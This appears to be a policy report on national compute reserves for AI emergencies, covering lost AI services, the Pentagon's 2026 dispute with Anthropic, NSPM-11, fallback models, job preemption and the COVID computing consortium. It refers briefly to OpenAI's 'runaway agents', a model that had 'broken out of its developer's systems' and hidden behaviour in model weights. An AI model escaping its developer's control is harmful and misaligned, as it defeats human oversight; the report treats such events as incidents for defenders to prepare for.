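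Lehane argued to Congress that defenders need secure computing as well as access to the best models. OpenAI would benefit from spending on both, but the argument is sound for classified systems, whose source code an agency cannot send to a commercial service. It also applies when an incident involves the developer's own models. In July 2026, for example, anyone defending against OpenAI's runaway agents might have hesitated to rely on an OpenAI model.

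### Four ways to lose a service

A government can lose an AI service because the vendor withdraws it, the government bans it, the model proves unsafe or the data centre fails. The cause determines how much of the old capacity remains usable, and therefore how much a reserve must supply.

| Cause | What the government loses | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor withdrawal | The model and any machines the vendor controls | Chips that it owns or rents from someone else |
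| Government ban | The model, from a date the government chooses | The old model until that date, and possibly its chips afterwards |
| Safety recall | Every copy of the model | The chips, and models that do not share the fault |
| Data-centre failure | The machines | The model, if another site can run it |

If a developer withdraws its model, whether an agency still has the computing to run a replacement depends largely on who owns the machines. US intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, so they would lose the model but keep access to the chips. An agency that buys access directly from the developer would lose both.

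A ban should be the easiest case, because the government controls the timetable and can keep the old service running while it prepares a new one. In a safety recall, it has no such time to prepare. A government that depended on a model like the one OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face incident would have had to replace it the same day. A private copy of the weights would not have helped, because it would have had the same fault. Other customers would also have needed substitutes, so rival vendors might have had little spare capacity.

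When a data centre fails, the government needs other machines to run the same model. This is the only one of the four cases where generic spare GPUs come close to being enough, provided the government or the vendor has a copy of the weights elsewhere.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented ban is the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that, until shortly before the ban, Anthropic had been the only AI vendor approved for classified military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth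 directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

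Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling blocked the government from cutting the company off more widely but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority relied on a 2018 procurement security law and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

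The Pentagon found other suppliers fairly quickly. In May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, could not switch as easily. The older chips on its classified networks could run Anthropic's Mythos but not the newest ChatGPT models, so the White House let it keep using an Anthropic model. By late May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract to continue the arrangement. The government had blacklisted Anthropic less than three months earlier for insisting on restrictions, but was now preparing to accept some of them. The contract left out the "any lawful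 use" wording and barred using the model on Americans' data, and White House officials wanted it to be a template for other companies.

The NSA lacked an alternative of similar quality that it could use on a classified network. Even a $9 billion request for new chips could not supply one within the 180 days that the Pentagon had allowed. The Next Web writes that the agency had no alternative, which is probably too strong, because older models from other developers could presumably have run on the older chips.

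### The rule against disabling models

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum meant to prevent vendors from switching off AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires these agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system their personnel depend on for their missions.

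The wording leaves some doubt about whether government approval can excuse all these actions or only modifications. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the approval exception to all of them. That reading is more workable, because otherwise a vendor could not switch off a faulty system even at the government's request.

The word "capability" sets a stricter requirement, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if a contract forbids this. To remove that capability, an agency would need the weights on machines that the vendor cannot reach. The vendor could still stop supplying updates and new versions, which the memorandum does not clearly prevent, and the agency's model would be outdated within a year or so.

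Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Applying this penalty to a vendor that threatens to withdraw a service could leave the agency without the service anyway. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, which gives the agency time to find a replacement.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects the rule to the Anthropic dispute and describes the use of several rival vendors as the memorandum's protection against relying on one company. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt models from multiple vendors, and it called for a plan to provide enough computing. The memorandum covers only national security work, so it does not protect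 a tax office or health service that depends on a commercial model.

### Replacing 20 billion tokens a day

The size of a replacement service depends on how much people use the original. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank that advocates a compute reserve for the Pentagon, puts peak US military use during the first 38 days of the war with Iran at 20 billion tokens a day. That was an increase of 4,425 percent, so the earlier level was about 440 million a day.

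Spread evenly, 20 billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. Planners have to separate input from output, because a model can process many input tokens at once but generates output tokens one after another. If 90 percent of the tokens are input, which is plausible for agents that read long documents and write short answers, the service has to process 208,000 input tokens a second and generate 23,000 output tokens a second.

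Throughput varies widely with the model, the chip and how quickly users expect replies. For the hypothetical dense model with a trillion parameters, a reasonable assumption is that one GPU can read 500 tokens a second or write 250. Reading then takes 417 GPUs and writing takes 93, or 510 in total. For a sparse model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, the assumed rates are 5,000 and 1,250, and the total falls to 60 GPUs.

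These totals would be enough only if requests arrived evenly around the clock. If people send a day's requests within eight hours, the service needs three times as many GPUs. Adding a quarter to that number allows for maintenance and breakdowns. The table shows the results, along with a second case in which the model generates half of all tokens.

| Share of tokens that are output | GPUs, dense model | GPUs, sparse model |
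|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,900 | 230 |
| 50 percent | 2,600 | 430 |

The 20 billion figure is the greatest uncertainty. DefenseScoop reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a much lower figure for the same war, 894 million tokens a day "in agentic workflows". He may have counted only part of the traffic, or given an average where the think tank gave a peak. At his figure, the dense model would need about 85 GPUs and the sparse one about 10, which in practice means two servers. A government that plans a replacement should therefore first measure its own use hour by hour, separately for input and output, which is one of the cheapest preparations it can make.

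Running a replacement service on 1,900 GPUs for the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed would take about 8.2 million GPU-hours, more than thirty times as many as the large investigation of a dense model. The service cannot pool all its chips, because unclassified, secret and top-secret networks need separate machines, and each network needs enough capacity for its own busiest hour. A single estimate for the whole government would therefore be too low.

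### Preparing a fallback model

A fallback model is a substitute that a government prepares before it loses its main model. Spare GPUs can run the fallback, but they would do little to speed up the work of preparing it.

To replace a withdrawn service, the government first has to choose a model that fits the available chips and does not depend on the same vendor, data centre or underlying model as that service. Products from different companies may run on the same model. The government also needs a contract that covers the agency that will use the model, and the NSA had no such contract with OpenAI.

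The next step is to test the new model, which may misread instructions that staff wrote for the old one, call software tools in a different format or refuse requests that the old one accepted. A practical test is to give both models the same sample of past work and have experienced users compare the results. For systems that act on their own, testers should also check what the model does when something goes wrong.

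The model then needs formal approval to run on government networks. Stanley lists the authorisations to operate a system and to connect it among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" that the Pentagon is trying to clear. Finally, engineers must connect the model to existing databases, user accounts and applications. This may take only a new address for a chatbot, but it takes more work for a military system such as Maven, which helps personnel choose targets and has models built into a much larger product.

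Regular use is the best evidence that a fallback works. A government could send perhaps 5 percent of daily traffic to the fallback model and raise the share for a day every few months. This costs more than keeping the model idle, but it would reveal problems such as an expired certificate or a missing permission before an emergency.

### What open-weight models can replace

Open-weight models are attractive as fallbacks because nobody can withdraw a copy the government has already downloaded. Running that copy on the government's own isolated machines would meet NSPM-11's rule better than any contract could. The memorandum explicitly allows agencies to adapt open-source AI, and Stanley names developers of open models among the companies working with the Pentagon.

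They can probably take over most routine office work today, such as summarising documents, translating, searching files, drafting text and writing simple code. Users would notice some loss of quality, but most of the work would continue.

They still trail the strongest closed models in long tasks that an agent performs without supervision and in finding difficult software flaws, which makes them weaker substitutes for that work. In cyber defence, a lag of even a few months can matter. A technology chief at the security firm SpecterOps, quoted in OpenAI's August announcement, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of intermittent attempts. This is a customer's praise in a company's own publicity, but if it is even roughly right, extra GPUs running an older model would be a poor replacement for the newer one.

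Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Running one on an isolated network stops its developer from switching it off or receiving data from it, but testers cannot rule out hidden behaviour in the weights, and a Western intelligence agency may refuse to approve it. Such an agency would have fewer models to choose from, and should choose while it can still compare them with the original service.

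## Machines the government owns

A government that owns its reserve can use the machines during an incident without negotiating for them. But it must decide what they do the rest of the time, which largely determines how much capacity it can call on and how quickly.

### Spares, duplicates and working machines

The government can keep spare machines idle until an emergency. They are available quickly because no other work has to stop, but the government pays for chips it rarely uses. Faults such as a failed network card or an outdated driver can also go unnoticed while the machines sit idle. Spares make most sense in small numbers, for work that cannot share a machine. A few isolated servers for examining a dangerous model are a good example, provided staff rehearse on them regularly.

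A duplicate is a second complete system that can take over a particular service from the first. It protects against fire, power failure or broken hardware at one site, but not against a faulty or withdrawn model, because both sites run the same model.

The third option is to run ordinary work on the machines and interrupt it in a crisis. This gives the most capacity for the money, but only machines whose work can be interrupted count as a reserve. If an agency has 10,000 GPUs and cannot interrupt the work on 7,000 of them, its reserve is 3,000 GPUs.

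### How to clear a busy machine

Users of a large shared computer usually submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs next and on which chips. The least disruptive way to admit urgent work is to put it at the head of the queue and let running jobs finish, so nobody loses any work. Many research centres limit jobs to a day or two. If every job lasts 24 hours and start times are evenly spread, half the machine is free after 12 hours and all of it after 24. That would be fast enough for most investigations but too slow for an attack that is already spreading.

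To free machines faster, the operator has to stop jobs that are already running, preferably after saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything a job needs to continue later. For a training run on a trillion-parameter model, the checkpoint could be 16 terabytes, which takes under three minutes to save at 100 gigabytes a second. The scheduler therefore sends a warning, allows a few minutes for the save and then stops the job.

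A job stopped without warning has to restart from its last automatic save. If it saves every two hours, it loses an hour's work on average, or 1,024 GPU-hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. Operators can also pause a job, but a paused job may keep its data in the GPUs' memory and leave too little room for the urgent model. In most large training runs the GPUs exchange results at every step, so taking a tenth of them stops the whole run. Evicting one large job therefore wastes less than taking some of the GPUs from each of ten.

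The operator then cleans the machines, changes their network connections and loads the new work. The dense replacement service worked out earlier needs 1,900 GPUs, or about 240 servers, each of which must load its own terabyte of weights. Reading those 240 terabytes from the same storage takes 40 minutes, or less if servers pass copies to one another. A practised team might therefore start the service within an hour or two, if it already has the weights and the new work is no more secret than the old. Moving a machine from open to classified work takes much longer, and moving it back may be hard.

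A long emergency can leave a very large backlog of evicted jobs. Suppose a computer is normally 90 percent busy and gives up 30 percent of its capacity for 180 days. Each day it falls behind by 20 percent of its daily capacity. Afterwards only 10 percent is spare, so clearing the backlog takes 360 days. Some users would give up or go elsewhere, which would shorten the queue but still leave them worse off. Preemption therefore suits bursts of work, such as an investigation or a week of patching, much better than running a replacement service.

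### Urgent computing for storms and tsunamis

Researchers have studied these problems for about twenty years under the name "urgent computing", mostly for natural disasters. The best-known American system was SPRUCE, which Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built in the 2000s for TeraGrid, a network of research supercomputers. Its designers borrowed an idea from the US telephone system, where certain officials hold cards that give their calls priority in an emergency.

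SPRUCE administrators issued tokens in advance to people whose calculations might become urgent. In a crisis, the holder activated the token, which opened a session of limited length, and submitted jobs at one of three levels of urgency. Each computing centre decided beforehand how to treat each level, for example by moving an urgent job to the front of the queue or, in the most serious cases, evicting running jobs. The designers also wanted users to keep their applications in "warm standby", with regular test runs on each machine, so that problems such as a missing software library would be found before an emergency.

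The token is useful because it settles who may interrupt whom before anyone is under pressure. A government could issue similar tokens to its AI evaluation institute and its national cyber agency. The rest of SPRUCE is harder to apply to AI incidents. A storm model is installed and tested before the storm forms, but investigators may not receive a suspect model's weights, or the software to run them, until after the incident has begun.

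Tohoku University in Japan automated the decision to suspend other jobs as well. After a large offshore earthquake, its system estimates the source, suspends other jobs on the university's supercomputer and calculates where the tsunami will flood, all in under half an hour. A computer at Osaka University provides a second site. Automatic preemption is acceptable there because instruments measure the trigger and the calculation is over within minutes. AI incidents rarely meet either condition, so a person will probably have to make the decision.

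The US National Weather Service is the best example of a working duplicate. It uses twin supercomputers, one in Virginia and one in Arizona. One produces the forecasts while the other does development and testing, and the service regularly swaps their roles, so it knows that either can produce the forecasts. A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, supplies and runs both machines under an agreement worth up to about $505 million, so the arrangement depends more on the service having exclusive use of the machines than on owning them.

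The weather computers use ordinary processors and would be little help with large AI models, but a government could copy the arrangement for an AI service that it must keep running. The second site could run evaluations and staff training in normal times. It would have to keep the same model version, user permissions and data connections as the first, or switching to it would fail.

### Public computers built for research

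Several governments already fund AI computers large enough for at least some emergency work. The sizes below are for late 2025, when several programmes were still expanding.

| Programme | Main machines | Nearest thing to an emergency claim |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Aurora, over 60,000 Intel GPUs; El Capitan, about 44,000 AMD chips; Frontier, over 37,000 AMD GPUs | Allocations that can cover national emergencies, and time at the directors' discretion |
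| US National AI Research Resource | A pilot that arranges access to other owners' machines | Ordinary applications for computing time |
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI, 5,448 Nvidia chips; Dawn, 1,024 Intel GPUs | Priority access for the AI Security Institute |
| EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body | JUPITER, about 24,000 Nvidia chips; 19 AI Factories selected | Special access in emergencies, within the EU's share of each machine |
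| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia chips | A separate partition for the weather service |

Most of these claims concern allocation, which is permission to use a certain amount of computing time. An allocation does not allow anyone to stop a job that is already running. A laboratory director can grant hours to emergency investigators within a day, but they may still wait in the queue behind a climate model. On the Energy Department's Perlmutter computer in California, users can choose a queue that charges a lower rate but lets the scheduler stop their jobs after the first two hours. Because these users have agreed to the interruption in advance, a centre that wanted an emergency reserve could make that queue larger.

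The American research resource has the least computing work of its own to interrupt, since it mainly connects users with machines owned by laboratories, universities and companies. EuroHPC's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and other firms, present a different difficulty because national governments control part of the time on the machines. In a crisis, an EU official might be able to release the EU's share of that time but not the host country's.

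**For an investigation**, these machines have enough chips, but most have the wrong security. The 512 GPUs in the earlier example are less than a tenth of Isambard-AI's total. Britain also has the best institutional arrangement on the list, because the body likely to investigate already has priority access. But Isambard-AI is a university machine with many outside users, so investigators would have to isolate part of it very thoroughly before loading a model that had broken out of its developer's systems. El Capitan is more secure, with guards and cleared staff, but it does classified work on nuclear weapons, and displacing that work would need a very good reason. Its AMD chips could also cause delay if the developer had written its software for Nvidia's.

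**Cyber defence** is a better match. The search for flaws in open-source software can be split into thousands of small tasks that fit between larger jobs, and little work is lost if one is interrupted. Much of the code is public, so an open research computer is secure enough. However, a public centre would be limited to open-weight models.

**A replacement service** is the worst fit for these centres. The dense version would occupy about a third of Isambard-AI for months. Research centres also close their machines for maintenance and design their support for scientists who can wait until after the weekend for help. An agency with thousands of staff needs a help desk, identity checks and engineers on call all night. Switzerland has shown, however, that a shared computer can run a public service with fixed hours, by giving its weather forecasters their own partition on Alps.

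### The American spending push of 2026

The largest recent effort to build government-owned AI computing is American, and it started with very little capacity on classified networks. Mahmood (2026) reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 GPUs for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, the 28 chips could hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model comfortably, or two with little memory to spare.

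Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Mahmood proposes that the Energy and Defense departments build or convert data centres with at least 100,000 H100s or the equivalent. They would be accredited to the top-secret level and able to resist attacks by the most capable foreign states, perhaps within 18 months. The proposal is modelled on Solstice, a computer of similar scale that the Energy Department planned with Nvidia and Oracle. A site of that size could in principle do all three emergency jobs at once. In the larger examples worked out earlier, the investigation needs about 500 GPUs, the replacement service 1,900 and the week of cyber defence 15,000, which together make up about 17 percent of the 100,000.

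Besides the $9 billion for the intelligence agencies, the administration requested $29.5 billion for a Pentagon "AI Arsenal" in the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon plans to build accredited data centres at several sites and fill them with government-owned GPUs, in place of the scattered clusters it had paid for until then. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another line in the same budget, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which may be part of the $29.5 billion.

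The weak point was the funding. The whole $4.2 billion, and at least some of the AI Arsenal, depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Pentagon was counting on $350 billion from such a bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that in November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen". Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel also thought Congress had run out of time.

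The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* salvages about a fifth of the $350 billion request by moving nearly $69 billion into the regular budget. The priorities the committee lists in introducing its bill, from munitions and drones to shipbuilding, do not include AI computing. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported in June that the House was working on its own bill, and that members had added a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases. In late November Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget.

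Other routes had produced few visible results. The White House's emergency request to Congress in June included $67.1 billion for military and intelligence activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request*. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complains that none of it was set aside for the AI software that the President's new directives required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey's company sells such software, as the article discloses, but the gap is real. In July the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that made AI a priority (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), but an authorisation bill sets policy and spending limits without supplying the money.

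The $800 million that the administration redirected in May is therefore the only part of the push that clearly did not need Congress to approve new money. The $9 billion may be further along than the public record shows, because the Senate bill also funds the intelligence agencies and much of their budget is secret. Amazon offered the agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in June (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Credits lower the bill but don't help an agency whose classified data centre has no suitable chips left.

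Even if Congress had passed the reconciliation bill, one-time money would be a poor way to pay for a reserve. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that stopgap budgets, which extend regular spending when Congress is late, do not extend reconciliation programmes. Almost a year after an earlier reconciliation law passed, the government had committed only half of the law's defence money. The committee was concerned mainly with munitions, but its point applies even more to computers, which need staff and electricity every month and new chips every few years.

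### The missing roadmap

The administration's plan for all this computing was due by 3 September. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, gave the President's science adviser and budget director 90 days to produce a roadmap for ensuring that every national security agency had adequate computing. According to the White House text, the roadmap should include high-security AI data centres and a range for testing AI systems, both subject to funding. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that a second memorandum, a week later, coordinated its cybersecurity rules with the roadmap. No public version of the roadmap seems to have appeared by early December. It may be classified or late.

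The public text of NSPM-11 suggests that the roadmap is about everyday supply. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover preparation for technical malfunctions and attacks and recovery from them, but the public text assigns no task that uses the term. The classified annex may do so. The memorandum does create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* describes as a reserve of outside experts. Those experts could be very useful in an incident, but they would still need computing power.

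An everyday shortage of computing power is easy to confuse with the lack of an emergency reserve, because both look like too few GPUs. In 2026 the intelligence agencies could not run the newest models on an ordinary working day. If Congress pays for new data centres, agencies with unmet needs will fill them, and the chips will already be in use if an emergency comes a year later. None of the public descriptions of the $9 billion or the AI Arsenal mentions capacity that anyone could take back from daily users in a crisis.

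The spending would still help, because a government can preempt work in an accredited building only if it has built one. But the reserve has to come from a rule about how the machines are used, and that rule is easiest to make before the first users start work. If one tenth of Mahmood's 100,000 GPUs ran only interruptible work, the government would have 10,000 for emergencies. Interruptions would cause some inconvenience, but the users would have known the terms from the start. Imposing the same rule later would mean taking machines from agencies that had come to rely on them.

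Owning the machines would not guarantee access to the models that run on them. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the company's supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

### OpenAI's case and the subsidy objection

OpenAI made the most prominent public argument for a standing supply in its 26 May 2026 letter to congressional leaders. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, counted data centres, energy and technical operators as part of strategic compute, along with the chips. OpenAI argued that models improve within months while new computing takes much longer to install, so a government that waits for each new model before buying machines will always be behind. It asked Congress to look beyond "a one time funding request" and compared the supply to the oil reserve because both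 would guard against shortages and foreign pressure.

The letter's main example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had it, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work in 2025, when o3 was among the best models available. This is good evidence that having a secure machine with suitable chips shortens the wait to use a new model. It is weaker evidence that such a machine would work as an emergency reserve, since the laboratory was doing planned research and the letter does not describe anyone being moved off the machine at short notice.

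Such an advantage may also be short-lived. Venado's Grace Hopper chips are a generation older than the Grace Blackwells that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed by May 2026. OpenAI's letter asks for compute that is "refreshable", which may be its most expensive requirement. The comparison with the oil reserve obscures this expense, because crude that the government bought in 1985 still works in a modern refinery. The comparison also leaves out the legal conditions for releasing the oil, which would be worth copying. The letter says only that the government should be able to deploy AI "when national security and public purpose demand it".

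OpenAI has a financial interest, since it sells the models that would run on the machines. The same letter promotes its Daybreak programme and its restricted cyber models. A larger government fleet would mean more customers for its products, and more Grace Blackwells would have removed an advantage that Anthropic then had with the intelligence agencies.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to this kind of public support. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already begun to bail out AI companies through direct investments, tax credits for data centres, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. It does not discuss a compute reserve, but the objection would also apply to one, because a reserve would give chip makers and model developers a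 dependable buyer and leave taxpayers with ageing hardware if demand for AI fell.

OpenAI had answered a version of this criticism in November 2025, after its finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company did not want such guarantees. He thought a national reserve of computing power made sense, but that it should be built to benefit the government, not private companies. Mahmood makes a related case for partnerships that would reduce the public cost by having companies help build secure data centres in return for a share of ownership or revenue.

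Both answers depend on terms that nobody has written yet. If the government owns the machines, can run rival and open-weight models on them, and pays for a licence only when it uses one, the purchase looks much like any other purchase of public equipment. If the hardware suits only one company's models, or the contract guarantees that company a minimum income, AI Now's description is fair. An emergency reserve is also small compared with the other purchases in this debate. The investigation and replacement jobs together need a few thousand GPUs, and anyone requesting far more should justify it by everyday use.

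### How the medical stockpile decayed

Buying machines does not guarantee that they will work years later. The Strategic National Stockpile, which inspired the federal pilot office for a computing reserve, was in poor condition when Covid-19 reached the United States. It had released about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it held roughly 12 million usable N95s and 30 million surgical masks. Health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, so the stock covered about 1 percent. Some of the masks that states received had expired, and a few batches had rotten straps.

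The contract to maintain the ventilators lapsed in the summer of 2019, and a dispute delayed the new contractor until the following January. More than 2,000 machines were unavailable when hospitals began asking for them. California received 170 that did not work and had to send them for repair.

A computing reserve could easily fail the way the stored ventilators did. It needs software updates, security approvals and model licences as well as repairs, and any of these can lapse unnoticed during a budget dispute if the machines are idle. Daily use is the best protection because researchers will complain the same day their jobs crash, whereas the stored ventilators had no users to report faults.

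The mask stockpile is a less useful comparison because an emergency uses up masks but not GPUs. It emptied because one crisis drew it down and nobody refilled it afterwards. A compute reserve needs new chips even if no emergency ever occurs, because perfectly maintained chips can become unable to run the newest models, whereas a ventilator from 2010 could still help a patient in 2020.

A hospital with a tenth of the masks it needs can protect only a tenth of its nurses, whereas an investigation with a tenth of the GPUs it needs can still finish, ten times more slowly. An old cluster can also still search code with an older model. The replacement service is the exception because, like nurses who need masks, its users all need it at the same time.

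## Research computers pooled in an emergency

A government without enough computers of its own may be able to borrow them. The main precedent is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a group of laboratories, universities, agencies and companies that lent supercomputers and cloud computing for free to researchers studying the virus. It worked much like a pooled reserve, except that nobody had arranged it before the emergency.

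### From first talks to first project

In early March 2020, American computing centres were offering help to Covid researchers separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for many university supercomputers, opened them to these researchers on 5 March, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had their own schemes. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account of how these efforts came together.

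IBM began exploring a joint effort on 11 March and won the support of several Energy Department laboratories over the following weekend. It approached the White House on 17 March. President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March, the first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March, fifteen days after IBM's first discussions.

The organisers moved this fast partly because they did without contracts. Each member instead agreed to a simple statement that it would provide computing and expertise free, at its own risk and without liability to the others. The organisers also borrowed a system for handling requests from XSEDE, an NSF programme that allocated time on research supercomputers and already processed nearly 2,000 requests a year. XSEDE's staff had a version for Covid research ready three days after they were contacted.

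### How a request reached a machine

Researchers submitted proposals through the XSEDE website and could name a preferred machine. A panel of scientists then judged how much each project might help against Covid, whether its method was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer, how much experience the team had with such machines and how much computing it would use.

If the panel recommended the project, a second committee, from the organisations lending machines, matched it with the machine the researcher had asked for or a suitable alternative. The researcher then went through the host's usual approval process, the only step that required a signed agreement. Hosts gave Covid requests priority and typically finished in a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected.

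The panel had 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. A Department of Energy timeline shows 50 active projects by 15 May, less than eight weeks after the launch. The National Science and Technology Council counted over 180 reviewed proposals and over 100 projects in October 2021. When Brase and colleagues wrote, the panel had reviewed more than 200 proposals and the consortium had supported more than 115 projects, a little over half of the proposals.

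### Converting 600 petaflops into GPUs

The consortium started with about 300 petaflops of computing (one petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second). Within several months it had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported in July that one new member was the Japanese centre that ran Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The members' machines contained more than 50,000 GPUs and 6.8 million ordinary processor cores.

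The comparison with a modern AI cluster depends on numerical precision. Supercomputer rankings measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits and suits physical simulations. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and chips do this coarser arithmetic much faster. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so 600 petaflops is equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s.

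The number of GPUs is a better basis for estimating the pool's capacity for AI work. Nvidia's V100, a common research chip in 2020, had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, against about 990 trillion for an H100. If all 50,000 GPUs had been V100s, they would have matched about 6,300 H100s. Dividing the 600 petaflops by the H100's 16-bit speed would wrongly give about 600 chips, because the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic.

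These totals count each machine's full capacity, including the large share that continued doing other work. The consortium had no common accounting system, so it lacked data on how much computing the projects used, which Brase and colleagues regret. The figure of 600 petaflops probably overstates the size of the emergency response by a wide margin.

### What the projects achieved

Some projects produced results that doctors or officials could use. A team at the University of Tennessee screened compounds on Summit, then the fastest American supercomputer, and on Google's cloud. Laboratory tests of its predictions found three already approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious. Two of the compounds the team identified had entered clinical trials by early 2022. Researchers at Duke University simulated air flow through a ventilator shared by patients with different lung resistance,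 and used the work to apply for emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. A team in San Diego published county forecasts of hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths on the California health department's website.

Other results were further from use in patients. PostEra, a chemistry company, and its partners completed over 300 laboratory tests of compounds proposed by volunteers and found 20 that worked against one of the virus's main enzymes. By the end of 2021, the projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products, an average of less than one per project.

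Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed", which is credible because they had helped to run the consortium and wanted a permanent successor, and so had reason to present it favourably. *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion article published in Scientific American a year after the launch, was more enthusiastic. It credited the computing effort with advancing research at unprecedented efficiency and said that structural modelling of the virus had sped up vaccine development. The ten projects that Brase and colleagues chose to highlight include one on how mutations might affect vaccines, but none that helped to develop a vaccine. It is also hard to know how much of the research depended on the pool, because a well-connected team might have found a computer without it.

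The projects closest to patients were the least successful. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had few links to the hospitals and agencies fighting the pandemic. Brase and colleagues think earlier contact with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could have helped significantly. Similarly, better data improved the work of METR's investigators at OpenAI more than extra GPUs would have.

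Because the consortium operated without contracts, it had no agreements on confidentiality or intellectual property and could support only open research that the teams would publish. This excluded companies developing their own treatments. The National Science and Technology Council added that a pool limited to fundamental research would be inadequate for cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and many defence uses. Responding to an AI incident would be much closer to these uses than to anything the consortium did.

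### The 2021 blueprint

The council's October 2021 blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve proposed replacing this improvisation with a standing organisation. A small program office would recruit the owners of machines, sign agreements with them and keep the application system running between crises. It would also negotiate with the agencies that might need the machines before an emergency began.

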